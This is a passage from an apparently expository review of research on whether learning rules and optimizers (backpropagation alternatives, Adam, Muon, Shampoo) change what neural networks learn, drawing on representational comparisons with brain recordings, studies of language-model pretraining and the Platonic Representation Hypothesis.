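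Training a deep network on an easy task doesn't show that a rule can handle harder ones, however. Mohammadi and Ororbia used digits and small pictures of clothing, and Innocenti and Achour also used simple classification tasks. In the digit tests above, networks needed only one or two hidden layers to get below 3% errors. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis, still names training very deep networks on datasets the size of ImageNet as the main challenge, "let alone large language models". Rules that train each layer separately have similar trouble. *The Price of Locality* (2026) tries to explain why Forward-Forward, a method that gives each layer its own "goodness" score to raise or lower, performs worse than backpropagation.

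Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, survey the field and find that the largest demonstrated systems still learn by backpropagation or methods close to it. Other rules' failure to scale may be partly due to hardware, because today's chips suit large batches of dense arithmetic better than scattered local updates. Until one of these rules scales, researchers cannot test how much credit assignment matters in a large language model.

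### When the representations should match

Equilibrium propagation with a weak pull and predictive coding with a large output variance compute almost the same updates as backpropagation, so they should give nearly the same representations if they start from the same weights and use the same optimizer. A match would confirm that the approximation works, but, like the reward rule's success in area 7a, it would be little evidence about whether the learning rule matters in general.

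Feedback alignment, e-prop and prospective configuration are more informative, because they can be trained on the same task as backpropagation but change the weights differently. They should agree with backpropagation most closely when the data and objective leave few good solutions, and differ more when training data are scarce or the network is much larger than the task requires. In the two-weight example, backpropagation, predictive coding and feedback alignment gave the hidden unit activities of 1.41, 1.38 and −2.20 for the same input. RSA and CKA would treat all three networks as identical, because they ignore sign and overall scale. With many hidden units, the rules could also differ in which features they encode most strongly, and RSA and CKA could detect that difference.

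There is no reason to expect a network trained with CLAPP or another layer-local rule to closely match one trained on labels. A mismatch would be hard to interpret because both the objective and the rule differ. A fairer comparison would use backpropagation to train a second network on the sum of the same layer objectives. Any difference would then come from whether later layers can influence earlier ones.

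## From 2020: experiments comparing what different rules learn

Once several alternatives to backpropagation could train a network, researchers could train the same architecture on the same task with different rules and look for differences inside the trained networks. Some rules train networks better than others, so the most informative experiments compare networks that perform equally well.

### Five rules in one small network

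*Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules* (Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, 2020) compared five learning rules on a small task. A linear network with 32 hidden units learned which of 15 properties belong to each of eight living things: two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. The properties form a hierarchy, so some pairs of items share many properties and others few. Because each item has its own input unit, the network can learn that an oak is more like a pine than a salmon only from their properties.

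Two numbers, γ and η, define the learning rule. If h is the hidden activity W₁x, ŷ the output and y the correct set of properties, the weights change by a small step proportional to

ΔW₁: W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ + a Hebbian term of strength η

ΔW₂: (y − ŷ)hᵀ + γ(yyᵀ − ŷŷᵀ)W₂.

The number γ sets how strongly the output layer feeds back to the hidden layer. When γ is close to 0 and η is 0, the rule is gradient descent. Setting γ to 1 gives contrastive Hebbian learning, and setting it to −1 gives a variant of predictive coding, in which the output suppresses hidden activity. Cao and colleagues call this variant "quasi-predictive coding" because it differs in detail from the standard model. A positive η adds Hebbian learning in the first layer, and a negative η adds anti-Hebbian learning there. Whatever the value of γ, error-driven learning stops once the network reaches a perfect solution.

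All of these rules except the strongly anti-Hebbian ones reached zero training error, but the networks learned in different ways. Children usually learn broad distinctions, such as animate versus inanimate, before finer ones. Their knowledge tends to change in fairly abrupt stages, and they sometimes believe things they can't have observed, such as that worms have bones. Gradient descent, contrastive Hebbian learning, moderately strong quasi-predictive coding, and weak Hebbian or anti-Hebbian learning reproduced all three patterns, but strong Hebbian learning did not.

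### The same distinctions at different speeds

The mathematics of linear networks explains much of this. A table of items and properties splits into independent patterns, called modes, each with a strength s. Suppose one property belongs to all eight items, two belong to four items each, four belong to two items each, and eight belong to one item each. The mode for what all the items share then has a strength of 3.9. The mode that separates plants from animals has a strength of 2.6, those that separate trees from flowers and birds from fish have 1.7 each, and those that separate the items within a pair, such as oak and pine, have 1.0 each.

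Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, give the formula for how gradient descent learns each mode from small starting weights. In this example, the mode's size in the network after time t is

π(t) = π* / [1 + (π*/π₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ)],

where π₀ is its starting size, π* its final size and τ a constant that depends on the step size. The curve stays near zero for a while and then rises steeply. If the starting weights are tiny, the wait is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network needs about 2.6 times as long to separate oak from pine as to separate plants from animals. The error falls in a separate stage for each level of the hierarchy.

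The other rules with η = 0 learn the same modes at different speeds. In the equations of Cao and colleagues, while the weights are tiny, a mode grows at the rate s(γs + √(γ²s² + 4))/2, which equals s for gradient descent.

| Mode | Gradient descent (γ = 0) | Contrastive Hebbian (γ = 1) | Quasi-predictive coding (γ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all items | 3.9 | 15.9 | 0.94 |
| Plant or animal | 2.6 | 7.9 | 0.89 |
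| Tree or flower, bird or fish | 1.7 | 3.8 | 0.79 |
| Within a pair | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.62 |

The first three rates are close together under quasi-predictive coding. This agrees with the simulations, in which quasi-predictive coding learned every level except the finest at about the same time.

The rules also learn different hidden layers. As in the example with one hidden unit, the data determine only the product of the hidden and output weights for each mode, which must equal s. Gradient descent from tiny weights makes the two weights equal. A positive γ puts more of a strong mode into the output weights, so the hidden layer encodes that mode less strongly. With γ = 1, the difference between plants and animals in the hidden layer is only about 1.2 times as large as the difference between oak and pine, compared with 1.6 times under gradient descent. In simulations by Cao and colleagues, the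 hidden layer also shifted from emphasizing the broadest categories to emphasizing the finest as γ rose from strongly negative to strongly positive, although every network did the task perfectly.

These differences affect how a network generalises new facts. Cao and colleagues taught trained networks a new fact, such as that an oak has some property m, by adding one output unit and training only its connections from the hidden layer. The gradient descent network extended the property to the other items in line with the hierarchy. A network with γ = 1 and a slight anti-Hebbian term (η = −0.001) didn't do this, even at the end of training, because its hidden layer gave neighbours such as oak and pine opposing patterns.

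The experiment is strong evidence against the view that the rule changes only the speed of learning. With the same data and architecture and no training error, the rule still changed both the hidden layer and how the network generalized. But the task constrained the hidden layer unusually little, with 32 units for eight items and no structure in the inputs. The lack of structure also put Hebbian learning at a disadvantage, because it learns from patterns in the inputs. Networks with strong Hebbian learning learned quickly, but their hidden layers no longer reflected the hierarchy. Cao and colleagues expect that Hebbian learning could produce the same broad-to-fine order of learning if the inputs were also hierarchical, so the effect of the rule depends on the data.

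Architecture also influences which solution a network reaches. Jarvis and colleagues studied tasks in which a network could produce some outputs either from features that items share or from a unit that identifies each item. Only the shared features let it generalize to new items. Ordinary networks trained by gradient descent never relied on the shared features alone. Networks divided into modules did, but only when the division matched the structure of the data exactly.

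### Identifying a rule from a network's statistics

In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) looked for the effects of learning rules in much larger networks, to find out what neuroscientists would have to measure in a brain to work out how it learns. They trained 1,056 networks, each with one of four rules: SGD with momentum (which adds part of the previous step to each new one), Adam, feedback alignment and information alignment. Information alignment replaces the fixed random feedback weights of feedback alignment with weights that learn, partly by a Hebbian rule. The tasks were naming the objects in ImageNet photographs, learning from the same photographs without labels, recognizing sounds, and sorting the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

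At regular intervals during training, they recorded summary statistics for each layer, such as the median weight and the overall size of the activations. They then trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from these statistics. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, rarely confused one rule with another, and it worked nearly as well on architectures that were not in its training data. It could identify the rule from either the weights or the activations alone.

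The classifiers also distinguished SGD with momentum from information alignment, although the two rules gave similar ImageNet accuracy in the ResNet architectures. Unequal performance therefore can't account for all the differences between rules. When the classifiers made mistakes, they were more likely to confuse Adam with SGD than to confuse the two alignment rules with each other. Adam and SGD differ only in the optimizer, so changes in credit assignment seem easier to detect from these statistics than changes in the optimizer.

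Still, a classifier's success doesn't show that networks trained with different rules represent the world differently. The classifiers could identify a rule just because it doubled the size of the activations, a difference that RSA and CKA ignore. Averaging the statistics over training reduced a linear classifier's accuracy, so scale explains some of the results but not all of them. The classifiers also used records from throughout training, and networks that change in different ways during training may still end up similar.

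Other evidence suggests that the end points of learning are harder to tell apart. Nayebi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kunin and colleagues, in which average responses from the inferotemporal cortex of adult monkeys looking at pictures weren't enough to distinguish many classes of learning rule, even when the architecture was fixed.

The objective also affected the classifiers' accuracy. On tasks left out of their training, they were least accurate when they had to generalize from networks trained with labels to networks trained without them, or from large networks on large tasks to small networks on CIFAR-10. The trace a rule leaves in a network therefore depends partly on what the network is learning.

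The simulations can also guide what to record in experiments on animals. Nayebi and colleagues added noise to the measurements and sampled only some of the units. Activations remained informative with a few hundred units, about as many as current electrodes record, but weights were useful only when the measurements had little noise. Recordings spread widely over the course of learning also worked better than the same number taken close together.

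### Four rules and a set of brain scans

Some studies use brain recordings to test which learning rule produces representations closest to those of an animal or a person. Lv, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing*, reviewed nine families of learning rule and compared the features these rules produce with brain scans and with EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp. Many of the rules are hybrids. In their Hebbian networks, gradients train the final layer, and their local-loss method uses backpropagation within each layer. A score for "the Hebbian rule" may therefore partly reflect backpropagation.

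Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained a small convolutional network on 8,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 with each of four rules: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). STDP strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. A fifth network kept its random starting weights. Leutenegger then used RSA to compare all five networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 pictures of objects. The scans covered V1, IT and the lateral occipital complex (LOC), which responds to objects.

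| | Test accuracy | V1 | LOC | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 | 0.004 |
| Agreement between people | | 0.051 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

The brain scores are rank correlations averaged over five random starts and three people. The last row gives the average correlation between one person's table of distances and the mean table of the other two, a rough guide to how a good model would score. All the numbers are tiny. The highest, 0.053, corresponds to about 0.3% of the variation in the ranks.

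In V1, every difference between conditions was larger than the uncertainty from the choice of pictures. In LOC, the networks trained by backpropagation, predictive coding and STDP scored higher than the untrained one, but no trained network was reliably better than another. In IT, none of the five networks, including the untrained one, scored reliably higher than another.

Measurements of LOC and IT agree so little from person to person that a real difference between rules could easily go unnoticed, so the results there are not evidence that the rules learn the same representation. In addition, the comparison in IT uses the first fully connected layer, which was trained by backpropagation even in the predictive coding and STDP networks. Three of the four trained networks therefore learned this layer by the same rule, although they received different features from the layers below.

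The differences in V1 are also hard to attribute to the rules. The networks trained with feedback alignment and STDP started with larger random weights than the others (a standard deviation about 2.4 times as large). Accuracy also varied widely, and feedback alignment, which had the lowest score in V1, had learned its task least well. Gokce and Schrimpf had found that the match with neurons rises with accuracy before it levels off, and a small network with an accuracy of 38.8% has probably not reached that point. But accuracy alone can't explain the ranking, because the untrained network had the highest score in V1.

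### Why the untrained network came first

The untrained network's score is a baseline that reflects only the architecture and the images. Truzzi and Cusack, and later Kazemian and colleagues, had also reported that untrained networks can rival or beat trained ones as models of V1. Leutenegger at first concluded from his results that architecture matters more than the learning rule in early vision.

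He has since revised that conclusion. The networks had trained on images 32 pixels wide, but he had tested them on images 224 pixels wide. When he tested a set of networks with the same architecture and training at 32 pixels, the untrained network no longer led, scoring 0.045 against 0.046 for the backpropagation network. According to a revision note, the main result also depends on the choice of analysis.

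*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) reanalyzes the same scans and adds the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has scans of eight people. Linear prediction with a penalty on large weights gave the opposite result. The backpropagation network did better than the untrained one in both datasets, at every level of spatial detail tested. In the original scans, it also did better than the networks trained with feedback alignment, predictive coding and STDP. STDP had narrowly beaten backpropagation in V1 under RSA, so the ranking of the trained rules also depends on the measure.

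Part of the explanation is how researchers prepare the scans. Each voxel has its own average response, so every picture produces some version of a shared pattern across the voxels. RSA based on correlations then treats two pictures as similar if both produce a strong response, because both patterns are close to the shared one. The table of distances therefore mostly reflects how strongly each picture drives V1, which depends largely on the picture's contrast. The untrained network's table depended even more on response strength, so it matched the scans well.

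Removing the shared pattern from the original scans cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, a lead appeared only when Leutenegger left the shared pattern in. That lead was 0.116, and it fell to −0.009 when he removed the effect of response strength from both the scans and the networks.

He tried 28 combinations of analysis choices on the original scans. The untrained network was clearly ahead in five, the backpropagation network was clearly ahead in nine, and the other 14 were inconclusive. The reanalysis doesn't prove that trained networks are better models of V1, because the untrained network kept its lead under one common measure, Euclidean distance. It does show that a difference of a few hundredths between networks, including networks trained with different rules, can come from the choice of analysis.

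A simple model of each picture's brightness and local contrast also predicted V1 better than any of the networks did. In the original study, a single brightness value per picture had scored 0.054 under RSA, about the same as the untrained network. The networks evidently modeled V1 too poorly to be a good test of which learning rule the brain uses.

Leutenegger's finding that backpropagation beat the untrained network in LOC, an area that responds to objects, has held up better. The advantage persisted when he gave every unit in the networks the same average and spread. Training therefore seems to matter in LOC, although the study didn't show which trained network was the best match.

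### Networks compared at the same accuracy

To fairly compare a rule that reaches 38.8% accuracy with one that reaches 75.0%, researchers would stop training the better network when it reaches 38.8%. A study that compares networks with recordings from the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in decisions, does something similar by tracking accuracy and similarity to the brain throughout training.

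*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) modifies direct feedback alignment by replacing each layer's fixed random feedback weights with a small helper network, which learns to predict the correct answer from the layer's activity. How the helper's prediction changes with that activity determines how the output error adjusts the layer, so the feedback can vary between inputs, as it does in backpropagation.

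On ImageNet, an image network called ResNet-32 reached 61.3% accuracy with the new method, compared with 44.2% for direct feedback alignment and 69.2% for backpropagation. These experiments divided the network into three blocks and used ordinary backpropagation within each block. For ResNet-32 on the smaller datasets, Lin and colleagues paired backpropagation with SGD and the other methods with AdamW, so those comparisons changed the optimizer as well as the feedback method.

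For the brain comparison, Lin and colleagues used recordings that Mante and colleagues published in 2013, from monkeys that had to judge either the motion or the colour of a display, depending on a cue. They trained recurrent networks on the same kind of task, using either backpropagation through time or their own rule. They followed the set-up of a 2025 study by Liu, Yang and Cueva, *Can biologically plausible temporal credit assignment rules match BPTT for neural similarity?*, which had used e-prop as its example of a biologically plausible rule.

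At several points during training, they measured each network's accuracy and its Procrustes distance from the recordings. Both networks became more like the recordings as they improved. Once accuracy was high, however, the network trained with the new rule was consistently closer to the recordings than an equally accurate one trained with backpropagation, so unequal accuracy can't explain the difference.

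The result comes from three runs on one set of recordings, so it needs replication. It is also weak evidence that the brain uses anything like the new rule. A network can match neurons better for many reasons, and the helper networks need gradients of their own, which raises some of the same questions about biological plausibility as backpropagation.

The experiments that match performance all find that the rule makes some difference. Cao and colleagues found differences in the hidden layer and in how networks generalize, Nayebi and colleagues in the statistics of weights and activity, and Lin and colleagues in the distance from neural recordings. But networks that reach a solution with different rules often learn the same main distinctions and, in the prefrontal task, move towards the brain data together. None of the brain comparisons also changed the training data, so they can't show whether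 changing the rule matters as much as changing the data.

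## From 2023: the claim that only the dataset matters, tested against optimizers

Developers of large language models and image generators nearly all use backpropagation, so for them changing the learning rule usually means changing the optimizer. In June 2023 James Betker, who had spent almost a year training generative models at OpenAI, wrote on his blog that this choice doesn't determine how a model behaves. He reported that almost every model with enough weights and training time "converges to the same point" if it learns from the same dataset. Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step, gave the same images as autoregressive models, which produce a picture piece by piece, and as generators with a different architecture. He concluded that a name like ChatGPT or Claude refers to a dataset.

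The post draws on experience and includes no experiment that holds the data fixed, changes one other thing and measures the result. It also gives no standard for how similar two sets of images had to be to count as the same.

There is still a good reason to expect something like what Betker saw. A generative model's loss is lowest only when its probabilities match the true frequencies in the data. If half the sentences with a certain beginning continue with "tea" and half with "coffee", the best prediction is 50% for each, whichever optimizer is used. Two models that come close to the lowest possible loss must therefore make nearly the same predictions wherever data are plentiful. But this argument doesn't cover inputs unlike the training data, and two networks can reach the same predictions through different representations. If the argument is right, the choice of optimizer should affect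 predictions on familiar inputs less than it affects predictions on unfamiliar inputs or internal representations.

### Four ways to use one gradient

Let G be the gradient for a table of weights W, and η the step size. SGD moves the weights by −ηG. Adam keeps a running average M of recent gradients and another, V, of their squares, and moves each weight by

−η M / (√V + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Shampoo and Muon treat the gradient as a whole table. Shampoo accumulates two smaller tables, L from GGᵀ and R from GᵀG, and moves the weights by −η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4). Muon, introduced in 2024, splits M into separate patterns of change, each with its own strength (a singular value), and sets every strength above zero to 1 before taking the step.

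Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the rows of its first gradient are (2, 1) and (1, 2). This gradient is the sum of a pattern of strength 3, which changes all four weights equally, and a pattern of strength 1, which raises two weights and lowers the other two.

| Optimizer | First step, apart from its size and sign | Strong pattern : weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 : 1 |
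| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | strong pattern only |
| Shampoo and Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 : 1 |

Adam removes the weak pattern here because it gives every weight a step of the same size. Shampoo and Muon give the same update only on the first step, because Shampoo keeps accumulating its tables after that.

The two-weight example showed how different steps can lead to different perfect fits. An optimizer's tendency to reach one fit rather than another, which the objective doesn't specify, is called implicit bias.

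### Solutions that differ in kind

Wilson and colleagues showed in 2017 that this bias can decide whether a model classifies new examples correctly. Pascanu and colleagues argue that it can also change the kind of solution a network learns. In their scrambled-digit experiment, Shampoo's representation had fewer dimensions and the network forgot less. They also trained a small network on the digits 0 and 1, then only on 2 and 3, and so on. The Adam network ended up accurate only on the last pair, even with a smaller step size. The Shampoo network kept some accuracy on earlier pairs, and its representations of different digits overlapped less. Their explanation is that plain gradients correct each weight as if the others were fixed, so many weights correct the same error at once and overshoot, which disturbs what the network has already learned.

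They also describe an update step that shrinks for weights near zero. These weights hardly move, so the network ends up with a few large weights and many it doesn't need. An earlier method got the same result by changing how the network computes its weights. The same bias can therefore come from the architecture or the learning rule, which makes it harder to say which matters more.

Muon's bias is easiest to see in linear networks. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified Muon without momentum. Gradient descent learns strong patterns first, as it did with the eight living things. Simplified Muon learns all the patterns at once. Both layers grow at a constant rate, so their product grows with the square of time, and a pattern of strength s is complete after a time proportional to √s. Simplified Muon would therefore finish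 separating oak from pine (strength 1.0) first and need about 1.6 times as long to separate plants from animals (2.6).

Dragutinović and colleagues then built a task in which this difference affects generalization. A network translates four numbers into four output vectors. There are seven kinds of input, each with its own code for the numbers, and seven kinds of output, all connected through one shared layer. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairings of input with output. Networks trained with gradient descent and with simplified Muon both fit these perfectly. The gradient descent network also got the other 35 right, and its shared layer used about four dimensions, as many as the task needs. The simplified Muon network failed on them and used many more dimensions. More examples of the 14 pairings would not help, because both networks already fit them. The team reports a similar failure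 to extrapolate in a small transformer trained with Muon.

Slower learning isn't always better, though. The same team added one pixel to each handwritten digit, and its position revealed the right answer. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mainly on the shape of the digit, while Muon relied more on the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, SGD learned it first and did worse than Muon on digits without it. So which optimizer's bias was useful depended on the data.

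Batch size matters too. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows that Muon learns patterns together when each step uses all the data, but goes back to learning strong ones first when each step uses a small, noisy batch. Small batches don't guarantee generalization, though, because the network that failed on the 35 pairings was also trained in batches.

### Longer training and equal loss

Betker's claim assumed "enough weights and training time". Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested whether longer training alone removes the influence of the starting weights. They trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and varied the size of its random starting weights by a factor of 25. With a small step size and 128 images per step, SGD fitted at least 99.5% of the training images at every starting size, but accuracy on new images ranged from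 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data left this gap essentially unchanged. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, the gap between the best and worst starting sizes was 4 to 5 percentage points.

Das and colleagues estimate that SGD becomes less dependent on its starting point roughly in proportion to (1/b) Σ η², where b is the number of images per step, η is the step size, and the sum runs over all steps. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of the usual 300 multiplies this quantity by about 17, while making the step size ten times larger multiplies it by 100. At a hundred times the original step size, SGD's gap fell to 8.1 points. A well-tuned recipe with momentum, a penalty on large weights and altered copies of the images closed the gap and reached 94.2%. The result supports a narrower version of Betker's claim, that well-tuned recipes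 reach the same accuracy on the same data, but is evidence against the idea that any recipe will do so with enough time.

Some tasks constrain the solution so tightly that tuning mostly changes when a network finds it. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. These networks memorize the training sums first and learn the general rule much later. They learned it sooner with a larger step size or a stronger penalty on large weights. Moving the layer that rescales activity also changed the timing, but all four versions ended up representing numbers as waves.

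The optimizer has more influence when the data are noisy. *Same Error, Different Function* covers forecasts of how much the prices of large American stocks will fluctuate, where a simple linear formula had a lower error than any of the networks. The team trained four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, using the same starting weights and data order. In every comparison but one of the 12, the transformer with Adam and Muon, two optimizers' forecasts were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those of repeated runs with either optimizer. The optimizers' forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical error, although the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Portfolios built from the forecasts had similar returns for their risk, but the amount of trading they required varied by up to 58%. These differences appeared on ordinary held-out data, so optimizers matter on familiar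 kinds of input too.

Networks with equal loss can also differ on individual examples. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the optimizer continuously between SGD-like and Adam-like steps by changing the power to which they raised the running average of squared gradients before dividing by it. At equal training loss, most effects of step size disappeared, but the power still affected how updates were distributed among weights. That is partly built in, since the power sets the distribution directly. More tellingly, changing the power in an image network also changed which images stayed hard. A more Adam-like step lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the worst ones.

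### Language models trained on the same text

The most direct comparison of optimizers with data comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. They trained a language model with 124 million weights on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using six optimizers, with the same starting weights and the same text in the same order each time. They then compared the models' losses on batches of new web text. If one model's loss is 3.0 on a hard batch and 2.0 on an easy one, and another's is 2.9 and 1.9, the second model is better on both batches, but the difference in loss between the batches is the same for both models.

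The losses of models trained with Adam and Muon differed by a nearly constant 0.07. An agreement score of 1 means that the difference is exactly constant. After 2,000 steps, each of the other five optimizers scored above 0.95 against Adam, even in the worst of ten runs. The result was the same for models with 0.7 billion and 4.5 billion weights, for independent starting weights, and for moderate changes of architecture. Changing the training text had a larger effect. When one model learned from web text and the other from scientific papers or computer code, the score stayed below 0.95 throughout training, even if both used Adam.

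This is strong evidence for the weak form of the claim, because it measures optimizers and data on one scale and specifies which ones were compared. It is weaker evidence that optimizers make no difference. Averages over whole batches can hide opposite differences on single words, and the loss depends only on the probability of the word that came next, so it doesn't show which other words the model gave high probability.

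The hidden activity of an Adam model also became less similar to that of each of the other models as training went on. The team measured this with cosine similarity, which compares activity unit by unit, so a rotation alone would also lower the score. CKA would have distinguished rotations from other changes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says it is an open problem in what sense large models trained differently learn similar representations, and names the choice of measure as the central difficulty.

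In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) calculated the effective number of dimensions in a layer's activity as (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along its principal directions. Rotation doesn't affect this measure. Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9. They then widened the feed-forward layers of a language model with about 160 million weights. For rare words and word pieces, doubling the width multiplied the effective number by about 1.4 with AdamW (a fitted exponent of 0.44) and 2.0 with Muon (1.02), though the AdamW fit was fairly loose. With longer training, AdamW matched the prediction quality of some versions of Dion, another optimizer that works on whole weight matrices, but the two kinds of model still spread their activity differently.

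Muon's wider spread is the opposite of what Pascanu and colleagues saw with Shampoo, a closely related optimizer. Changing the optimizer can alter a representation in one direction on a small sequence of digit tasks and in another on web text, so neither result describes matrix optimizers in general.

### More data and larger models

If optimizer differences came only from insufficient training, they should shrink as data and models grow. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. They used nearly 600 language models of 30 to 600 million weights, pretrained with AdamW or Muon on 150 million to 154 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then fine-tuned the models on smaller datasets, such as mathematics questions, and measured how well each model learned the new material and how much worse it became at predicting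 the pretraining text.

Muon always reached the lower pretraining loss, but its lead was smaller in larger models given the same number of tokens per weight. In fine-tuning, Muon models learned more and forgot less when they had little pretraining data, but AdamW models did better on both measures when they had enough. On the mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest. The result also held when Li and colleagues chose the pretraining settings for the best outcome after fine-tuning instead of the lowest pretraining loss.

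They explain the reversal by how well a model's correct answers survive small disturbances. They measure this by how far the right answer's score exceeds the average wrong score, divided by the spread of the wrong scores. If the right answer scores 10 and the wrong ones average 4 with a spread of 2, the ratio is 3. Fine-tuning disturbs the scores, so a higher ratio makes the right answer less likely to change.

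In a simplified model of memory, Li and colleagues proved that after one step, gradient descent's ratio rises relative to Muon's as the number of facts per dimension grows, and ends up higher by a factor approaching 3π/8, or about 1.18. In that model, more data doesn't eliminate the difference between the two optimizers. One step of plain gradient descent is very different from training with AdamW, but simulations of longer training and the ratios in the actual language models showed the same trend.

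Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, reached a more favourable view of Muon. In their experiments, image and language models trained with Muon coped better with corrupted inputs and adapted better to new tasks. Part of the disagreement may arise because they scored fine-tuning only by performance on the new task, while Li and colleagues also counted forgetting. Ruan and colleagues also gave the optimizers equal training budgets, so Muon's lower loss may explain some of its advantage.

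Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with two other optimizers, Lion and Sophia, in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, and also found that the lowest loss didn't give the best model for later use. All three optimizers gave similar results, but Sophia had the lowest loss and AdamW had the best scores on other tasks.

Unfamiliar kinds of text are a harder test than new web text. When Zhang and colleagues gave their web-trained language models scientific papers and computer code, the optimizers agreed less than on web text, but their agreement generally rose with training. On random strings of tokens, they never clearly agreed. These results fit the argument from plentiful data if the web collection contains some scientific writing and code, as seems likely. By contrast, no training example showed the 35 missing pairings in the translation task, and the optimizers disagreed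 on them even after both had fitted the data perfectly.

Betker's observation therefore holds up best for average predictions on material like the training data, when there is plenty of that material and the training recipes are well tuned. The largest model in these language comparisons had 4.5 billion weights, and the largest in the fine-tuning study had 600 million, so the claim that AdamW's advantage after fine-tuning would keep growing in the largest commercial models is an extrapolation. The experiments measured only prediction, accuracy and forgetting, so they leave open whether an optimizer can change what a model values.

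## From 2024: the hypothesis that capable models converge on one representation

Betker's claim was about models trained on the same dataset. A year later, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) extended it to models trained on different data. They proposed that networks converge on a single representation as they become more capable, whatever their architecture, objective or training data, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the shared representation would be a statistical model of the world behind them.

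If the hypothesis holds, the choice of dataset matters less than Betker thought, as long as the data contain enough information about the world. The learning rule would presumably also matter very little.

### Comparing pictures with captions

Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two sets share. Suppose a photograph of a lighthouse has ten coastal scenes as its nearest neighbours in the vision model, and the captions of two of those scenes are among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption in the language model. The lighthouse then scores 0.2. Two unrelated models would average about 0.01.

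The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. CLIP, which was trained on captions as well as images, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, but this agreement fell after further training to classify ImageNet photographs. A new objective and dataset can therefore move a model away from the representation on which models supposedly converge.

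Huh and colleagues also compared the representations of 78 vision models, grouped by how many of a set of visual tasks they could solve. The most capable models had similar representations, while the weak ones varied more.

The highest agreement between vision and language models was 0.16, which means that 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched on average. That is far above chance but well short of the maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

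### Three proposed causes

The first proposed cause of convergence is the number of tasks. Every training example and task rules out some representations, so a model that must do many tasks has fewer to choose from. Predicting internet text counts as many tasks at once, because the next word may depend on grammar, geography or arithmetic.

The second is capacity. Even if one representation is best for a given objective, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks may learn different approximations. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation and therefore to each other.

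The third is a bias towards simplicity. Huh and colleagues suggest that deep networks favour simple fits to the data, and that this bias grows with size. Without it, larger networks could differ more from one another, because they can fit the same data in more complicated ways.

The third cause depends partly on the learning rule. Simplicity can come from the objective, for example through a penalty on large weights, but Huh and colleagues argue that networks favour simple solutions even without one. The work they cite for this includes a study by Gunasekar and colleagues, which also showed that the learning rule can change which perfect fit a linear model reaches. If simplicity makes large models converge, a rule with a different bias might make them converge on a different representation.

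### Why pictures and text could share a target

Huh and colleagues support the idea of a shared target with a mathematical argument about contrastive learning. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations, some from nearby moments and some from unrelated ones, and learns to tell which are which. It does this by giving each observation a list of numbers, f(a), so that multiplying the lists for two observations entry by entry and adding up the products gives a similarity score. For the best possible learner, this score is

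f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + a constant,

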